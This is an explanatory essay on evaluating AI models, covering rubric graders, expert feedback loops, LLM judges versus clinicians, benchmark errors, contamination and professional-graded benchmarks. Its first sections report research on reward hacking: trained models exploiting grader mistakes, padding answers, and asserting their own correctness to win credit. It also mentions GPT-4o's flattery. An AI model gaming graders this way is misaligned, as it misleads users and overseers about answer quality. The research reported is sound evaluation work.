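A rubric gives a grader more guidance than a set of comparisons, but training can exploit its mistakes as well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics, and in others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the grader had newly begun to give credit. A panel of three leading models then checked whether the answers really met them. These are the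 shares of new credit that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria when it graded the untrained model's answers, but training then steered the model towards answers that this grader overrates. On HealthBench, the model trained with this weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving until training ended.

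Both graders made the same types of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated. In the rest, it accepted a statement that was related to the criterion but not the same. An expert could prevent some of these mistakes by writing narrower criteria, for example by splitting "adjusts the dose for weight and kidney function" in two.

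A better grader doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. A strong grader had guided the model's training, and strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the original when they judged without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happens because many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, which encourages longer answers with more claims.

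Models can also learn to claim that their own answers are correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded 4,096 answers from a model trained on rubrics, after telling the grader not to reward such claims by themselves. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Under the original grading, all eight answers had earned full marks on 41% of questions, so the rubric could no longer be used to separate good answers from bad ones on those questions.

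One early remedy, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), drops a few random criteria at every training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. The paper's own method repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were when the model didn't have the rubric. This probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score was still at or near its highest when training ended. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training and ask an expert again.

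### Going back to the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a training loop that returns to the expert repeatedly:

1. Train the model against a grader until the expert's opinion of its outputs begins to fall.
2. Stop and have the expert assess fresh outputs in writing.
3. Use these assessments to update the grader.
4. Continue training with the updated grader.

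In these experiments, a stronger language model served as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The grader was initially the same model being trained.

For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took around 100,000 judgements, far more than a small group of human experts could supply. It raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 for the research plans. They then measured how much of this improvement the cheaper methods could recover:

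| Model in training | Grader | Share of the improvement recovered | Expert judgements needed, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original instructions | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Qwen3-8B | Updated instructions | up to 35% | about 1/50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | about 80% | as few as 1/20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on more judgements | 100% | 1/3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Original instructions | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
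| Haiku 4.5 | Updated instructions | about 35% | about 1/30 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned | 100% | 1/10 |

To update the grader's instructions, the expert model wrote a rubric based on ten outputs that it and the grader had both assessed. Ye and Benton produced many such rubrics and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. The story-writing run used about 3,000 expert judgements, mostly to compare rubrics and watch for over-optimisation. Only the first update helped much. For Haiku, the updated rubrics gave no better results than the original instructions.

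The fine-tuned graders learned to reproduce the expert's whole written assessment. They needed thousands of judgements from the start, because fine-tuning on only a few made the story grader worse. The smallest story-writing run began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 in each round, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000. If a human expert spent five minutes on each judgement, the first 3,000 would take 250 hours and the first 20,000 almost 1,700, so the method still requires a lot of expert time despite its large savings.

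The expert's written reasons proved essential. Ye and Benton trained one grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as many judgements as the run that used the most. Training against this grader led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. Graders that learned from the written feedback alone did as well as graders that also learned from the scores. However, the score-only grader also gave its scores without reasoning first, which may partly explain why it did worse.

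The expert's review of fresh outputs also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the story training from the beginning with a grader from the second or third round, Qwen recovered the whole improvement. It did not do so with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories.

Ye and Benton tried showing the grader outputs on which its own repeated scores varied most, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better grader than choosing outputs at random. They tested this only on instructions, which can hold just five or ten examples, and chose from about 100 outputs at a time, so this is weak evidence about searching 100,000 answers for a rare fault, where a good filter can clearly help.

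A language model is probably easier to imitate than a human expert. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded a story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points out of 100, and it applied the same standard to every story. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about a chatbot's boundaries would have given a grader contradictory judgements to learn from. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. They also measured success by the scores of Claude Opus 4.1, their stand-in for a human expert, so we don't know whether human readers would have preferred the stories.

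### Model graders and Rwandan clinicians

All of these experiments relied on models to check other models, so it matters how closely model graders agree with professionals. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 524 questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians had answered each question. Other Rwandan clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as possible harm, missing information and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians rated each answer and discussed any difference of more than one point.

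Five model graders rated the same answers, using the same rubric and four examples of human ratings. A grader counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too generous on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. An equal average of all five graders matched the clinicians on only one criterion. A weighted average matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues had chosen the weights to fit the clinicians' scores.

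None of the graders found any demographic bias (unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity) in about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians found some. Combining graders can balance one that is too harsh with one that is too generous, but it doesn't help when they all miss the same thing.

Some graders also strongly favoured long answers. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Using Gemini's ratings as a reward would probably make a model wordier.

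These results are much worse than those for HealthBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it examined. The difference may come from the rubrics, since HealthBench has yes-or-no criteria for each case, while the Rwandan rubric uses broad marks. The graders in Rwanda also received no local medical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think better instructions might narrow the gap.

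The clinicians were biased too, favouring answers by other clinicians much more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family. Most had only three years of experience. A model that disagrees with them may therefore occasionally be right.

### Where a cheap grader is good enough

The best argument for model graders is their price. The clinicians received $9.17 for each answer they rated, while the most expensive model cost about 12 cents per answer. At that price, a model could grade the 800,000 answers in a large training run for less than $100,000.

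Model graders are also consistent. When the same model graded the answers again, its ratings agreed closely with its earlier ones (an average kappa of 0.90), whereas the average for pairs of clinicians was only 0.32. If a grader always scores half a point too high, a developer can still use it to compare two versions, because the error cancels out. A bias toward long answers doesn't cancel out if one version's answers are longer. Consistent grades can also be inaccurate, and the average kappa between a model and a clinician was only 0.22.

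Williams and colleagues think model graders may be acceptable where some imprecision does little harm, such as in ruling out grossly unsuitable models, but that it is too early to do without human experts.

A health service could have a model grader read all 100,000 of the day's answers, for about $12,000, and pass the worst to clinicians. For another $2,750 or so, the clinicians could also check 300 random answers that the grader had approved, without seeing its ratings, which might anchor their own. If they found no errors, the error rate among the approved answers would probably be below 1%. The developer could use any errors they did find to improve the grader before training a model against it.

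## Why is a benchmark score a weaker check than review of real work?

When clinicians check 300 of the answers a model gave in a day, they see how it served real users. A benchmark uses tasks somebody chose in advance, so a developer can run it before the model has any users and without paying anyone to read the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, on which the Qwen Team tested its training methods, contains 500 past problems from 12 public software projects written in Python. The tasks work like the ones the Qwen Team made for training. The model receives the unrepaired program and a description of the problem, and its change has to pass the tests that came with the original repair. Other tests check that the rest of the program still works. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of problems it solves.

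### What the total leaves out

A customer who sees a score of 80% on a 500-problem benchmark can work out that the model failed on 100 problems, but not why. The developer who ran the benchmark has the failed attempts and can study them, but that requires someone to read the work.

A benchmark score covers only the tasks chosen for the benchmark. If all 500 questions in a dosing benchmark give the child's weight in kilograms, a model can score 100% and still cause an overdose at a clinic whose database stores weights in pounds, because it may read the pounds as kilograms.

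Benchmarks usually don't penalize wrong answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.9 points on average. In real work, by contrast, a lawyer who files a guessed citation can lose the client's case.

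### Four maintainers and 296 code changes

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified scores with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

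Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of problems with an accepted change / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

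The adjustment may underrate the models. The human changes were already part of the projects, and a maintainer who recognised one would probably accept it, which would raise the baseline. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook a lack of new tests, which helped the models.

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons:

- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.
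- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't solve the original problem, although it had passed the tests.

These reasons show progress that isn't visible in the merge rate. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Opus 4 solved many problems on which the older model had failed the tests, although its code was bad. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models. A developer can act on such a finding, for instance by training on the project's style rules.

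METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after reading the maintainer's comments. The agents might have met the standard if they had been able to do the same, or if they had received better instructions. The study therefore shows how much the benchmark score overstates the quality of unreviewed work, but it doesn't show the limit of what the models can do. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use.

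The gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this result is weak because it depends on which models METR includes. Those models are also old now. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that even large gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months. He may be right, but maintainers would have to review the code again to show it, because a higher test score wouldn't.

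### Errors in the answer key

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would also reject any change that fails the tests. This is doubtful, because the tests themselves can be wrong. Recent audits have found many faults in benchmarks that developers relied on:

| Benchmark | Share with faults | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% of 138 hard problems | At least six engineers per problem |
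| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of 731 tasks | AI agents with a researcher, and five engineers per flagged task |
| FrontierMath | 42% of 350 problems | An AI-assisted review, followed by people |
| MedCalc-Bench | About 27% of 1,047 test cases, by a model's estimate | Physicians, for 50 disputed cases |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details missing from the problem description. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. For example, one original repair fixed three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

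About 82 of the 138 problems are faulty, and these make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated the faulty share at 5% to 10% after examining 40 hard problems.

METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems, though the sample was small and not random. Even if the models had actually solved all of the benchmark's faulty problems, and maintainers had accepted those changes as often as the others, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15, and the main conclusion would still hold.

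After its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew this advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because only 70% are sound. A model can pass a broken task when the tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%.

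The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before they saw the agents' analysis. They found 249 broken tasks and the agents found 200. But both examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had picked out, and nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

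Expert review exposed or confirmed many of these faults, but experts had also let them through at the start. For SWE-bench Verified, three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI kept 500. One round of review before release was evidently not enough. Later reviewers had the advantage of being able to study how models had failed.

### A faulty key as a teacher

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate medical risk scores from a written description of a patient. Doctors use these scores to help decide whom to admit or treat. GPT-4 helped produce the answer key by extracting the facts from each description, and a script then calculated the score from those facts.

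In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute a clinical benchmark's answers in five runs, without seeing the old ones. A new answer counted if at least four runs agreed, or if three did and another came very close. The new answers suggested that at least 27% of the old ones were wrong or belonged to questions with no answer. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken the patient's haemoglobin level for that of albumin, a different blood protein. Another question required a correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

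Because a model had produced this estimate, physicians recalculated 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the old one in 10. Only one physician reviewed each case. The old key is surely right more often overall than in this sample, which was drawn from the most disputed cases. Still, Ye and colleagues found that scoring against the old key understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

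They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in exactly the same way, except that one earned its rewards from the old key and the other from the new one. On the physicians' 50 cases, accuracy changed as follows:

| Answer key used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 28% | 38.4% |
| New | 28% | 51.9% |

Ye and colleagues found that training a model with the old answer key produced less than half as much improvement as training it with the new one. The difference is largest on these cases because the two keys disagree most there. It was 8.7 points on 887 test cases, although they also used the new key to grade that comparison, and only about one point on three related medical tests. They trained only one small model, but the result is direct evidence that errors in a benchmark can end up in a model's weights.

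### Finding the questions that experts should reread

Physicians can't recalculate every answer in every benchmark. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the models' own results to choose questions for experts to review. They start from the common assumption that a total score sums up a model's ability. This leads to a formula called the Rasch model:

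P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Stronger models are then more likely to get any sound question right, so results on each question should rise with the total score.

Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a benchmark. If the best three answer a question correctly and the other two don't, the correlation between results on that question and total scores is 0.87. If the answer key is wrong and only the two weakest models match it, the correlation is −0.87, and an expert should review the question. Truong and colleagues also measure how results on a question correlate with results on all the other questions.

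Researchers flagged suspect questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of those questions had real faults. Some faults were trivial. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a grader that accepted "$5" but marked "$5.00" and "5 dollars" as wrong. Such errors can change a ranking, though. When earlier researchers corrected GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last place to second.

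The method can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. If every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. This is a serious limitation on the hardest benchmarks, where a question that no model can answer may be very difficult or broken.

### When a correct score still misleads

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number.

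GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one case, it referred in its written reasoning to a later version of the software that contained the missing detail. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much such memories raise a score. They wouldn't help with a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

Keeping the problems private reduces this risk, but a benchmark's funders may still see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has many of its solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on those that Epoch AI held back. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-back problems and 52% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically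 significant, so this comparison gives no clear sign that OpenAI's access helped its model.

Companies also choose which scores to publish. If two models are equally good, each will win about ten out of twenty benchmarks by luck, and either company can publish only the ones it won. Companies also choose the software around the model, which can affect the score. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 on SWE-bench Verified with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different ones.

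A company can also choose which of a rival's scores to report. Vellum, which sells software for building AI products, points to OpenAI's chart of GPT-6 Astra's results on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The chart lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4%, which makes OpenAI's lead look larger than other published results do.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. SWE-bench Verified, which many people read as a test of software engineering, consists mostly of bug fixes with clear descriptions. Brand and Denain found that almost half of its problems come from one project, the web framework Django, and that engineers estimated about 90% of the repairs would take less than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python programs, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or deal with a vague request.

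Choosing problems that are easy to grade can narrow a test in the same way. *FrontierMath* uses problems with a definite answer, such as a whole number, so that software can check the answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that such problems take rather different skills from other mathematical work, such as writing proofs.

### What benchmarks do better than reviewers

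Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, as METR says, and they are fast and cheap enough to run on every new version. They are also more consistent than people. A well-built test suite produces the same result on the same code every time, whereas the maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted.

A benchmark is good at catching regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one, because it repeats the same tasks. Suppose the old version solved 400 of 500 problems and the new one solves 380, failing 30 that the old one solved and solving 10 that the old one failed. Luck alone would produce such an uneven split only about 0.2% of the time. The developer can then start looking for the cause in those 30 problems.

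Errors in the answer key matter less when comparing two versions of a model if they affect both equally. This may be why correcting 42% of FrontierMath hardly changed the ranking. But GSM8K shows that we can't assume the effects will be equal.

Developers can also train models on benchmark material, as with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Even training on MedCalc-Bench's faulty answer key improved a small model. But once a developer trains on a benchmark, a higher score on the same tasks is poor evidence of progress, because the model may be over-optimised for them. The developer needs other tasks for the final test. A benchmark also catches only the regressions that its tasks cover. GPT-4o got good offline results despite its flattery because the tests didn't cover flattery.

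### Benchmarks that professionals write and grade

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine a fixed set of tasks with expert judgement. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task comes with a professional's finished product, which takes about seven hours to make on average.

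Other professionals grade the 220 public tasks by comparing a model's work with the human's, without labels, and explaining which they prefer. A comparison takes over an hour. Even without labels, the graders may recognise a model by its style, and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human's or better. The figure for the best model has since risen to about 74%.

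The graders' explanations showed that GPT-5 often lost because of bad formatting, so Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. The benchmark supplied every step of this correction, from detecting the problem to checking the result, although the fix changed only the model's instructions and not its weights.

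The win rate counts all losses equally. Other experts examined the GPT-5 work that had lost and rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning that it could do serious harm in real use, for example through a wrong diagnosis. Most often, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better after all.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate how much time a model saves when an expert has to check its work and redo it if it isn't good enough:

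expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average public task and 109 minutes to review the model's version. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the expert, but with review the task takes only 11% less time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, using the model was slower than doing the work alone.

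The review would cost much less if software could do it. OpenAI trained a grader that agrees with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agree with one another on 71%. Neither figure is high, since chance alone would give 50% if each comparison had only two possible verdicts. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts. These rates also don't show whether the grader's mistakes are random or favour a particular style, which a model could learn to exploit during training. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper option but still recommends human experts.

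GDPval's tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. As in METR's study, the model can't ask a colleague questions or revise its work after comments.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs an adapted version of GDPval without OpenAI's expert graders. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons with Sol. Yet Astra did better on several other benchmarks. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped work too early. Someone who knows the job would have to read Astra's work to find out.
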